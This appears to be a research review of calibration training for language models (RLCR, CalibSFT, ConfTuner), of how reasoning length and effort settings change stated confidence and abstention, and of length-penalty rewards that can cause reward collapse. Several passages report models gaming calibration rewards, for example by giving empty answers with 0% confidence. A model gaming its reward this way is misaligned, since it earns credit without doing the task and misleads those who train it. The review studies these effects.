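The next table gives averages over eight mathematics datasets and eight general ones. All versions start from Qwen3-8B and train on mathematics.

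| Version | Maths accuracy | ECE | AUROC | General accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.3% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 45.4% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Correctness reward | 64.2% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 43.9% | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.14 | 0.80 | 46.4% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 44.0% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 45.7% | 0.18 | 0.71 |

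The supervised stage alone matched RLCR's ECE on mathematics and beat it on general questions. But it did not raise accuracy on mathematics, and it made the model worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on general questions. Combining it with RLCR gave the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC on both mathematics and general questions. Unlike the warm-up that Damani and colleagues tried, CalibSFT did not reduce accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. Training with the correctness reward again improved ECE slightly on the kind of task used in training and worsened it on other tasks.

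### Training the confidence and leaving the answers alone

Another way to prevent a model from earning reward with wrong answers is to stop the confidence reward from affecting the answers. *Rewarding Doubt*, a method from Bani-Harouni and colleagues, takes a model that has already learned to answer and trains only its stated confidence. It uses a log score with a capped penalty, because a wrong answer at 100% confidence would otherwise receive an infinite penalty.

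In Wang, Luo and colleagues' comparison, *Rewarding Doubt* had an ECE of 0.17 on mathematics and 0.24 on general questions. With CalibSFT first, these fell to 0.14 and 0.19. Without CalibSFT, it was slightly worse calibrated than RLCR on mathematics and better calibrated on general questions, with nearly the same accuracy. Wang, Luo and colleagues reran the method themselves and had an interest in showing that CalibSFT, their extra stage, helps every method.

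Damani and colleagues tried a similar approach with the Brier score and no correctness reward. When the score affected the whole reply, accuracy fell to zero because the model gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. When it affected only the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, well below RLCR's 0.69. The researchers suggest that a model already trained for correctness may be a poor starting point, which would fit the finding about narrow starting confidences.

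Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid sampling confidences. After the model has answered, they read off the probability πᵢ that it gives to each confidence from 0% to 100% and minimise this loss:

loss = sum over i of πᵢ · (i/100 − correct)²

If the answer is wrong and the model gives a probability of 0.8 to "90%" and 0.2 to "30%", the loss is 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.666. Over many similar questions, the average loss is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the confidence nearest its true chance of being right. The loss includes every possible confidence each time, so the model can learn about an unusual one without having to write it. But the training push on each value is proportional to its probability, so a very rare confidence becomes more likely only slowly.

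Training on HotpotQA reduced Llama 3.1 8B's expected calibration error (ECE) on that dataset from 0.48 to 0.04, and its average ECE over five datasets from 0.28 to 0.11. Ministral 8B's average fell from 0.44 to 0.19. Qwen2.5-7B's fell only from 0.38 to 0.29, and its ECE on GSM8K barely changed. The method also helped when the researchers asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, although they had trained the models on percentages.

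The experiments with RLCR and its successors described here all trained models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial assistants. Li and colleagues report that *ConfTuner* can calibrate the outputs of GPT-4o, a large deployed model. But they treated GPT-4o as a black box, so this result is about the confidence attached to its answers and doesn't show how the same training would affect GPT-4o itself.

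### Several answers, each with a probability

A single confidence can show that an answer is doubtful, but not what else might be right. A doctor who reads "appendicitis, 40%" would also want to know the other likely diagnoses. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) therefore extends RLCR to replies with several different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences.

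Averaging the squared errors prevents the gaming described above. With three answers, each squared error has a weight of one third, so even at zero confidence a right answer adds 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67 to the reward, while a wrong one adds nothing.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers in one reply. They compared it with a version trained with ordinary RLCR, which they sampled three times. Coverage reflects how many correct answers are among the three.

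| Task | Version | Coverage | Accuracy of top answer | ECE of top answer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | Three replies | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 | 1,378 |
| Medical diagnosis | Three answers in one reply | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 | 510 |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | Three replies | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 | 1,782 |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | Three answers in one reply | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 | 622 |
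| Programming | Three replies | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 | 518 |
| Programming | Three answers in one reply | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 | 251 |

Coverage improved on all three tasks, with less than half as many tokens as separate replies, which often repeat the same answer and much of the reasoning behind it. In medical diagnosis, however, the top answer became less accurate, so someone who reads only that answer would be better off with the ordinary version. The reward for a right answer is the same wherever it appears in the list, so training doesn't favour putting the best one first.

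Calibration got worse on HotpotQA, where the ECE of the top answer rose from 0.13 to 0.31. The right answer was among the model's three answers for fewer than 30% of the questions, so the three confidences should usually have added up to much less than 100%. But Puri and colleagues found that the model strongly tended to make them add up to 100%. In one of their medical examples, it gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%, which leaves 0% for any other disease.

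The reward favours lower total confidence when all three answers are doubtful, but the model didn't try lower totals often enough during training to learn this. CalibSFT addresses the same problem by first showing a model examples of low confidence, though Wang, Luo and colleagues tested it on replies with a single answer.

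## How longer reasoning changes stated confidence

RLCR improves the calibration of a model's stated confidence by rewarding it directly. Longer reasoning can also change stated confidence without such a reward. Some researchers have found that reasoning improves calibration, and others that it makes models more overconfident. They often made different comparisons, though, with some testing reasoning models against ordinary ones and others giving a single model increasingly large token budgets.

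### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

The main evidence for improvement comes from Yoon and colleagues, who compared six open reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model worked through a question, assessed how sure it was, and picked one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%). The researchers used 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two of the sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, mostly test recall. Reasoning improves accuracy very little on those two, so more correct answers are unlikely to explain a lower expected calibration error (ECE).

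| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.77 | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.72 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.78 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.75 |
| GLM-4 | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.68 | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.64 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.78 | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.72 |
| EXAONE-3.5 | 71.5% | 0.130 | 0.75 | 51.1% | 0.302 | 0.72 |
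| EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 68.7% | 0.104 | 0.76 | 45.2% | 0.288 | 0.74 |

On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence levels. R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range, though it rarely went below 55%. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was hardly any higher, so most of its improvement came from lower average confidence. GLM-Z1 also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

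Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons, but that count isn't reliable. In the preprint's main tables, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode have identical scores on all six question sets, which is almost certainly a copying error. Without those two models, the reasoning models did better on every measure in 20 of 24 comparisons. The four exceptions include one that Yoon and colleagues didn't count, R1-Distill-Qwen's slightly higher expected calibration error on a set of mathematics questions.

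The lower ECE depended on how the researchers asked for confidence. When models wrote their own probability instead of picking a level, three of the four reasoning models tested did not have lower ECE on NonambigQA, and GLM-Z1 did clearly worse than GLM-4 (0.306 against 0.217). All four reasoning models still had higher AUROC on both recall sets.

Most of the paired models also differed in training, and any of those differences could explain the gap, including preference training that favours confident wording. Qwen3 avoids this problem because its thinking and non-thinking modes use the same weights. The main figures for its thinking mode are unusable, but Yoon and colleagues ran a separate test in which models expressed confidence only in words such as "likely". In that test, turning on thinking cut Qwen3's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78, while accuracy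 rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

### What the reasoning contributes

To find out when confidence changes, Yoon and colleagues cut off each model's reasoning at every tenth of its length and made the model answer immediately. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen was asked which Athenian reformer set up the Council of 500, and it correctly answered "Cleisthenes" at every point. Its confidence rose when a supporting fact appeared in the reasoning, fell when Pericles came up as an alternative, and rose again when he was ruled out.

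On the two recall sets, the reasoning models' calibration generally improved as the reasoning went on. The ordinary models showed no such trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before any reasoning.

The researchers then edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and had the model state its confidence again. In one version, GPT-4.1 removed hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". In another, GPT-4.1 removed alternatives and backtracking, leaving only the reasoning that supported the final answer.

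| Reasoning before the answer | TriviaQA ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.063 | 0.76 | 0.187 | 0.72 |
| Hedges removed | 0.109 | 0.84 | 0.262 | 0.78 |
| Alternatives and backtracking removed | 0.161 | 0.73 | 0.341 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.69 | 0.359 | 0.62 |

The unedited version here omits the model's separate assessment of its own confidence because the edited versions also lacked it. Including that assessment made little difference. It lowered ECE on TriviaQA from 0.063 to 0.042 and slightly raised it on NonambigQA.

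Removing the alternatives and backtracking worsened ECE the most, and on TriviaQA the result was slightly worse than with no reasoning. But AUROC changed little on either set, so the edit mainly raised the model's confidence for right and wrong answers alike. The edit also removed hedges. In one published example, a hesitant discussion of whether the Order of the Elephant is Danish, Swedish or Norwegian became a few flat statements that it is Danish. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the original reasoning lowered confidence because the model had weighed alternatives or because the text was full of doubt.

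Yoon and colleagues prompted three ordinary models with three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning. All three models imitated its style and became better calibrated on both recall sets. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.80. The gains for Qwen2.5-Instruct and EXAONE-3.5 were smaller.

When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to the end of a reasoning model's text to make it continue, its calibration did not necessarily improve further. They conclude that the quality of slow thinking matters more than its quantity.

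### Larger budgets for one model

The best-known evidence for deterioration comes from Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They varied the thinking budget of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0 to 24,576 tokens. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), experts rate their confidence in many findings as low, medium, high or very high. The researchers hid the ratings on 300 such statements and asked the model to guess them.

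Accuracy rose from 41.7% with no thinking to 45.0% at a budget of between 64 and 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the largest budget. With 300 statements, the early gain is ten more correct guesses, which could easily be chance. The later fall from the peak is 28 guesses and is harder to attribute to chance.

The guesses also became too high. By the researchers' measure, the model's overconfidence grew from 6% with no thinking to 21.3% at 384 tokens. On a second task, guessing how strongly a cancer agency had classified substances as causes of cancer, it grew from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens. These increases all came within the first few hundred tokens of a budget that went up to almost 25,000, although Lacombe and colleagues write that larger budgets "consistently" impair calibration.

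The study counts the model as overconfident if it guesses "high" when the experts chose "medium". This isn't calibration in the usual sense, because the model doesn't say how sure it is of its guess. The results show that a larger budget made the model overestimate the experts' confidence, but the study didn't measure the model's confidence in its own answers.

Lacombe and colleagues also compared different models, and reasoning looked better in that comparison. On a scale where each step between labels counts as 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, guessed 0.07 too high on average, compared with 0.23 for the older Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.28 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also newer, so its smaller error may not come from reasoning. Still, reasoning can look good or bad on the same task depending on whether the comparison is between models or between reasoning budgets.

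### When confidence rises faster than accuracy

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked models how confident they were in their own answers and varied the amount of reasoning. They ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort on five sets of questions. On average, more reasoning improved accuracy and calibration, but the results differed between question sets.

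On the science test GPQA, going from low to high reasoning effort raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE got worse. A model usually can't work out such a fact by reasoning if it never learned it.

Both results seem to have the same cause: extra reasoning raised confidence whether or not it produced better answers, so calibration improved only where accuracy rose even more. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. On GPQA, ECE fell by 5.5 points while accuracy rose by 10.8, so average confidence would have risen by about 5.3 points. Mei and colleagues also measured ECE on questions that a model got wrong at all three effort levels. Accuracy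 on these questions is zero, so ECE equals average confidence, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

The questions that models still got wrong after reasoning longer make the extra reasoning look worse than it is, because any increase in confidence on them counts as harm. The same increase would count as an improvement on questions that a model always gets right. AUROC would show whether confidence rose more on right answers than on wrong ones, but Mei and colleagues measured ECE and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence group.

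*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes that models report higher confidence after longer reasoning because the reasoning becomes more consistent with itself as it grows. A result from Yoon and colleagues fits this hypothesis. R1-Distill-Qwen became more overconfident when given edited reasoning that contained only the points in favour of an answer.

Their unedited reasoning had the opposite effect. Assuming R1-Distill-Qwen was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on TriviaQA fell from about 85% with no reasoning to 77% with the full text. The difference may arise because going from no reasoning to some gives a model its first chance to consider other answers, which can lower its confidence, while going from low effort to high may mostly add support for an answer it has already settled on. No study described here tested this directly, which would require measuring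 one model's stated confidence at every reasoning budget from zero upwards on questions with known answers.

*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that models tend to state higher confidence when their reasoning is shorter. But this compares replies to different questions, and easy questions would produce the same pattern because they need little reasoning and deserve high confidence. The finding therefore doesn't show that cutting the reasoning short on a hard question would make a model more confident.

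Calibration also depends on what a model reasons about. In another test, Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning and answer to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it for a new confidence. A neutral request to reconsider slightly worsened average ECE. Asking the copy to find flaws improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA. Claude's calibration got worse, and the share of its answers with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled, so reviewing an answer can evidently reinforce confidence in it.

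### Effort settings on newer models

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Bayesian elicitation means asking an expert to estimate an unknown quantity and say how uncertain the estimate is. The models estimated 400 figures, such as the percentage of Germans who score extremely high on conscientiousness, and for each gave a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time.

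The models' ranges contained the true figure only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the effort level. Averaged over the models, higher effort made the ranges wider relative to the estimates, but it did not significantly improve how often they contained the true figure or how well the estimates fit. The choice of model made a far larger difference, with Claude Opus 4.5's ranges containing the true figure 42.6% of the time and those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 9.5%.

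The averages combine models that responded differently to higher effort. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71% of the true figure at low effort to 39% at medium and 37% at high, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed near 23%. For two other models, the comparison is biased against high effort because the low-effort scores cover fewer questions, which were probably easier. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no usable answer to 88.8% of the questions because it ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro gave no usable answer to 21.5% at low effort. Both models answered every question at high effort.

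Hobor and colleagues got much closer to 95% coverage with conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to correct the ranges. For each of these questions, they divided the model's error by the width of its range, then found the value that about 95% of the ratios stayed below. To correct a new range, they multiplied its width by that value and extended the range that far on each side of the estimate. If the value is 2 and a model estimates 30% with a range of 25% to 35%, the corrected range runs from 10% to 50%.

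An effort setting doesn't reliably indicate how much a model reasons. In one model tested in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), visible thinking appeared in none of 720 runs at low effort, none at medium and 24 at high. A study that found no difference between low and medium effort on that model would have compared two sets of answers with no visible reasoning. Across eight models and four benchmarks, *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that higher effort often raised overall success but could fail on tasks that lower effort solved.

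### Evidence that reasoning can't supply

Many of the questions that extra reasoning didn't help with depend on facts the model may not have. Lacombe and colleagues tested an alternative, letting the models search the web. Accuracy at guessing the IPCC's labels rose from 48.7% to 89.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 45.0% to 88.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash's tendency to guess too high also shrank by more than half. The researchers conclude that access to information limits models more than depth of reasoning does.

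For this task, however, a model can find the answer by searching. The IPCC prints the confidence label in brackets after each statement, and the researchers built their dataset by extracting those labels, so a model that finds the original sentence can copy the label without judging any evidence. The jump to 89.3% shows that looking up a published judgement works better than guessing it.

Hobor and colleagues tested models on figures that were calculated from raw data and did not appear word for word in published sources. Search made the estimates worse overall. Models with search beat the same models without it on only 39.8% of matched questions. Typical error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2's error fell by about half, but on only 32 questions, too few to rule out chance. The researchers suggest that search disrupts models that already have good internal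 knowledge. That explanation fits Gemini 3 Pro better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose typical error on the full set of questions was about 80% even without search.

Reasoning may help more when the evidence is already in the prompt. *QuantSightBench* (2026) gave models background information and asked them to give a range for each number they forecast. Higher effort generally made the ranges narrower and better calibrated, although GPT-5.1 gained little. The forecasts were still overconfident. Ranges from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro contained the true value less often than requested at the 80%, 90% and 95% levels, with the largest shortfall at 95%. The contrast with Hobor and colleagues' results fits the idea that reasoning needs evidence to work on, but this is only suggestive because the two studies also used different questions and models.

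### Questions that have no answer

When a question is unanswerable, the best reply is to abstain or ask for more information. For example, if someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kg but doesn't say what the dog weighs, no amount of reasoning can supply the weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some lack necessary details, and others rest on false premises or ask about things nobody knows. The benchmark counts a reply as abstention if it points out the problem or expresses uncertainty.

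Two reasoning models abstained on these questions 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary models they came from. They often invented the missing details, and sometimes gave a definite final answer even after expressing doubt in their reasoning. This happened even on mathematics and science questions, which reasoning training covers most. Larger thinking budgets raised accuracy on answerable questions but generally reduced abstention further. Since a larger budget leaves the weights unchanged, the extra reasoning itself seems to cause some of the drop in abstention.

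Training probably contributes as well. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They found that the final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, reduced abstention, as expected when training rewards correct answers.

The drop in abstention doesn't directly contradict Yoon and colleagues' results. One of the two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama, is closely related to R1-Distill-Qwen, which stated its confidence more accurately than its ordinary counterpart. But Yoon and colleagues asked for a confidence level on questions that had answers, while *AbstentionBench* measured whether a model would express doubt unprompted on questions that had none. A model could give a definite dose for the dog and still report low confidence if asked. The *AbstentionBench* scores also depend on a small language model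 that judged whether each reply was an abstention, and whose judgments matched human labels only 88% of the time.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) later found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but often fail to abstain when it can't. If so, a longer reasoning budget may help less than a clear instruction about when to decline. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions to the model) increased abstention, though they doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

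## Training rewards that penalise long reasoning

Users can shorten a model's reasoning with a token budget or an effort setting, and developers can train a model to write less. The usual correctness reward doesn't favour short reasoning, since a right answer earns 1 whether it took 50 tokens or 2,000. Every token takes computing time, so many developers now subtract a length penalty from the reward.

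The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a reasoning model from the South Korean company Naver and cites the expense of running such models. The model's developers added "Think for maximum N tokens" to each training question, with N between 1,024 and 16,384. They took the training rewards from *L1* (2025), a method that trains a model to keep to a length stated in the prompt.

### Four ways to charge for length

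With a hard cut-off, the training program stops any reply that reaches a fixed length and marks it wrong if it hasn't given its final answer. A gradual penalty starts at one length and grows up to a second, longer one, so a reply just over the first limit loses only a little reward.

A group-relative length penalty compares the length of each reply with the lengths of the model's other replies to the same question. If they range from 10,000 to 14,000 tokens, the 10,000-token reply gets the best length score, so hard questions aren't penalised just for needing long replies. *ERR+* (2026) measures how many standard deviations a reply's length is from the group's average, then caps the effect so that one extremely long reply can't obscure the differences among the rest.

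The fourth design gives a bonus for brevity only when the answer is right. *ERR+* combines the last two designs by withholding its bonus from short wrong answers. AutoThink, a method covered in the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), rewards longer wrong answers more than shorter ones.

*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) compares several reward designs on Qwen3-8B. The averages cover seven test sets in mathematics, science, programming, common sense and long documents. AIME 2025 is a set of 30 difficult competition problems.

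| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.9% | 8,298 | 68.5% |
| Cut-off at 16,000 tokens | 69.8% | 7,633 | 67.0% |
| Cut-off at 8,000 tokens | 68.6% | 6,337 | 61.9% |
| Gradual penalty from 8,000 to 10,000 | 67.6% | 5,954 | 58.9% |
| Penalty relative to the group | 64.8% | 4,583 | 50.2% |
| Higher reward for shorter right answers | 68.8% | 6,841 | 63.6% |
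| Penalty for tokens after the first right answer | 69.0% | 6,349 | 63.9% |

The researchers present their own method, in the last row, as a better trade-off than the alternatives, but the crude cut-off at 8,000 tokens comes within half a point of its accuracy at the same average length. A variant that also drops the summary at the end of the reasoning does look better, with 68.7% at 5,925 tokens. Otherwise the designs offer roughly the same trade-off, in which saving more tokens means losing more right answers. The penalty relative to the group had the lowest accuracy, but it also shortened replies the most, so the table doesn't show that it would do worse at the same length.

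### How a short wrong answer earns a reward

Suppose the reward is correctness minus 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens, and the model writes two replies to a question. Training with GRPO reinforces whichever reply scores above the pair's average. The table gives each reply's reward, followed by its difference from that average.

| Pair of replies | No length penalty | Penalty on every reply | Penalty on right answers only |
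|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 (0) | −0.1 (+0.2) | 0 (0) |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | 0 (0) | −0.5 (−0.2) | 0 (0) |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 1 (0) | 0.9 (+0.2) | 0.9 (+0.2) |
| Right, 5,000 tokens | 1 (0) | 0.5 (−0.2) | 0.5 (−0.2) |

When both answers are wrong and the length penalty applies to every answer, the average reward is −0.3, and training reinforces the shorter answer because it scores above that average. Without a length penalty, training would reinforce neither. If the penalty applies only to right answers, both wrong answers score zero, and training still favours the shorter of two right answers.

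A right answer in the group weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. If a third reply is right and takes 3,000 tokens, it earns 0.7 and the group's average reward rises to 0.03. Training then discourages both wrong answers, but it discourages the long one four times as strongly as the short one.

The original version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes small differences in length count as much as large ones. Two wrong replies of 1,000 and 1,010 tokens get rewards of −0.1 and −0.101. After the division they score +1 and −1, the same as the replies of 1,000 and 5,000 tokens.

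### When training collapses

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, hold this effect responsible for a failure called reward collapse, in which replies become too short for effective reasoning and accuracy drops sharply. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 15,000 mathematics problems with 11 different rewards, leaving the other settings the same. These are the results on MATH-500 after 1,200 training steps (1,000 for the correctness reward):

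| Reward | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Correctness only | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Bonus for short right answers, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Bonus for short right answers, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| The same bonus, plus a length term of weight 0.01 on wrong answers | 65.8% | 901 |
| Penalty on every reply | 68.0% | 561 |
| ACOER | 88.4% | 2,134 |

Training collapsed even when the length penalty on wrong answers had a weight of 0.01, one-thirtieth of the weight on right answers. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a small penalty is enough to cause collapse. A bonus limited to right answers can fail too, as the second run in the table shows. Lee and colleagues suggest that when most replies in a group are right, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in length among them. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on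 the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, gave up on GRPO for the same reason, after seeing lengths fall very quickly in training.

The case against penalties on wrong answers is weaker than it looks, because the printed formulas don't match the explanation, which requires short wrong answers to earn more than long ones. In the runs with a small length term, a wrong answer of ℓ tokens earns −β(1 − ℓ/L), where β is the weight and L is the maximum length, so short wrong answers earn less. Another reward gave every wrong answer −1 whatever its length, and training with it also collapsed. Among the rewards that led to collapse, only the penalty on every reply has a printed formula that favours short wrong answers. The other formulas may contain a sign error, or something else may have caused those collapses.

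Contrary to another claim by Lee and colleagues, the scores can't grow without limit as the lengths in a group become more alike, because in a group of 16 no reply can be as much as four standard deviations from the average. Dividing by the standard deviation does still make trivial differences in length matter.

Lee and colleagues' remedy, ACOER, gives a bonus only for right answers and compares length with a budget that follows the recent average. It raises the weight of the bonus slowly while accuracy holds and cuts it faster when accuracy drops. They report higher overall accuracy with over 60% fewer tokens, but these two results come from different tests. On MATH-500, ACOER used 62% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell from 88.8% to 88.4% overall and from 78.4% to 74.6% on the hardest problems. Accuracy rose on MATH-Hard with 56% fewer tokens and on AIME 2025 with 33% fewer, though the AIME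 gain was only from 9 problems to 11. Accuracy on OlympiadBench stayed the same. Lee and colleagues say that ACOER's accuracy gains over stable methods, such as the plain correctness reward, aren't statistically significant.

The large saving in tokens is probably real, but the reported figures for ACOER come from a single run on one small model. The plain bonus was stable in one run and collapsed in the next, so one stable run is weak evidence that ACOER is stable.

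### Which steps disappear

The method in *Correct, Concise and Complete* targets one kind of step. Leaving aside the format, the reward for a reply that ends with the right answer is:

reward = 1 − (tokens after the first right answer) / (all tokens)

A model that reaches the right answer after 3,000 tokens and uses another 1,000 to check it receives a reward of 0.75, but would have received 1 if it had stopped at the answer. If the first answer is wrong and the last 1,000 tokens correct it, the reward is 1, so a successful correction is not penalised.

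However, whether a check is redundant depends on the answer key, which the model doesn't have when it decides whether to check. Suppose its first answer is right 80% of the time, and a check takes up a quarter of the reply and corrects half of the errors. Without checks, the average reward is 0.8. With them, it is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.7, even though accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. If the other assumptions stay the same, checking raises the average reward only when the first answer has less than a two-thirds chance of being right.

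After training, the right answer appeared fewer times in each reply, which the researchers take as a rough sign of less repeated checking. On one AIME 2024 problem, the original Qwen3-8B reached the answer, 116, and verified it seven times. The trained version verified it two or three times (the count differs between the text and the caption), and the variant without the final summary did not verify it at all. Wrong replies also became shorter, although the reward did not penalise their length.

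The researchers call the lost checks unnecessary. That seems right on MATH-500, where accuracy rose slightly, from 93.6% to 94.0%. But accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by 4.6 points, so some of the missing text was probably useful. The researchers didn't count how many errors the original model's checks had caught, which would have shown whether the checks were necessary.

Ling and colleagues' models normally write a marked thinking section before the answer. After training with a length bonus, they included this section in only 26 of 1,319 replies to GSM8K's school problems and 162 of 500 on MATH-500, but in all 30 on AIME 2024. The short replies could still contain some working. For example, one adds two sums of money, subtracts the total from the target and stops, using 54 tokens instead of 265.

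### How short is too short

A length penalty can favour a less accurate model even when it applies only to right answers. Under the earlier penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, a model whose 5,000-token replies are right 80% of the time receives an average reward of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, while one whose 1,000-token replies are right 50% of the time receives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A right answer of 12,000 tokens receives −0.2, less than the 0 for a wrong answer. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) notes that simple combinations of correctness rewards and length penalties often reduce performance.

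Ling and colleagues avoid negative rewards for right answers by adding a bonus to 1. Their Powered Length Penalty gives a right answer 1 + α/√length and a wrong one 0. With α at 4, cutting a reply from 600 tokens to 300 raises the reward by 0.07, while cutting one from 10,000 to 7,000 raises it by less than 0.01. The pressure therefore falls mostly on questions that the model can answer briefly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on GSM8K alone, with these results:

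| α | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.6% | 1,629 | 92.4% | 4,141 | 54.7% | 12,816 |
| 4 | 90.1% | 218 | 91.3% | 1,906 | 55.7% | 9,058 |
| 8 | 91.9% | 139 | 88.5% | 1,362 | 50.7% | 9,618 |
| 10 | 87.6% | 133 | 78.9% | 816 | 42.3% | 7,242 |

At α = 4, the model used almost 90% fewer tokens on GSM8K and lost 2.5 points of accuracy. Between α = 8 and α = 10, accuracy fell sharply on all three sets. Ling and colleagues describe a length below which a model can no longer perform well, but no single length fits the results. Accuracy on GSM8K dropped 4.3 points when replies shrank by only six tokens, and on AIME 2024 the model did much worse while still writing more than 7,000 tokens. A developer would have to find the limit separately for each kind of problem, and these models were never trained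 on the harder kinds.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) found that a moderate length penalty can improve accuracy. Three small models were trained with penalties of different strengths, and accuracy was often highest at an intermediate length. With a penalty, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 24.7% of AIME 2024 problems at about 6,600 tokens, compared with 19.5% at over 12,000 tokens without one. The penalty also applied to wrong answers, so penalising long wrong answers doesn't always ruin training, at least over the few hundred steps of these runs.

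Strengthening a length penalty brings diminishing returns. In *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026), longer replies were less often right early in training, so much of their text could be removed without hurting accuracy. The link between length and error weakened as training went on, and stronger penalties reduced accuracy more for the same cut in length.

### Abstention after training for shorter reasoning

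In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models before and after various kinds of training for shorter reasoning. One test, from FaithEval, uses questions that can't be answered from the accompanying text and measures how often the model acknowledges this. The table shows the results for models trained with *L1* to match a stated length ("exact") or stay below it ("maximum").

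| Model | Before | Exact | Maximum | Average tokens before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 51.0% | 34.6% | 36.6% | 1,125 → 395 and 409 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.2% | 56.4% | 58.4% | 373 → 362 and 343 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 79.0% | 76.2% | 523 → 373 and 326 |

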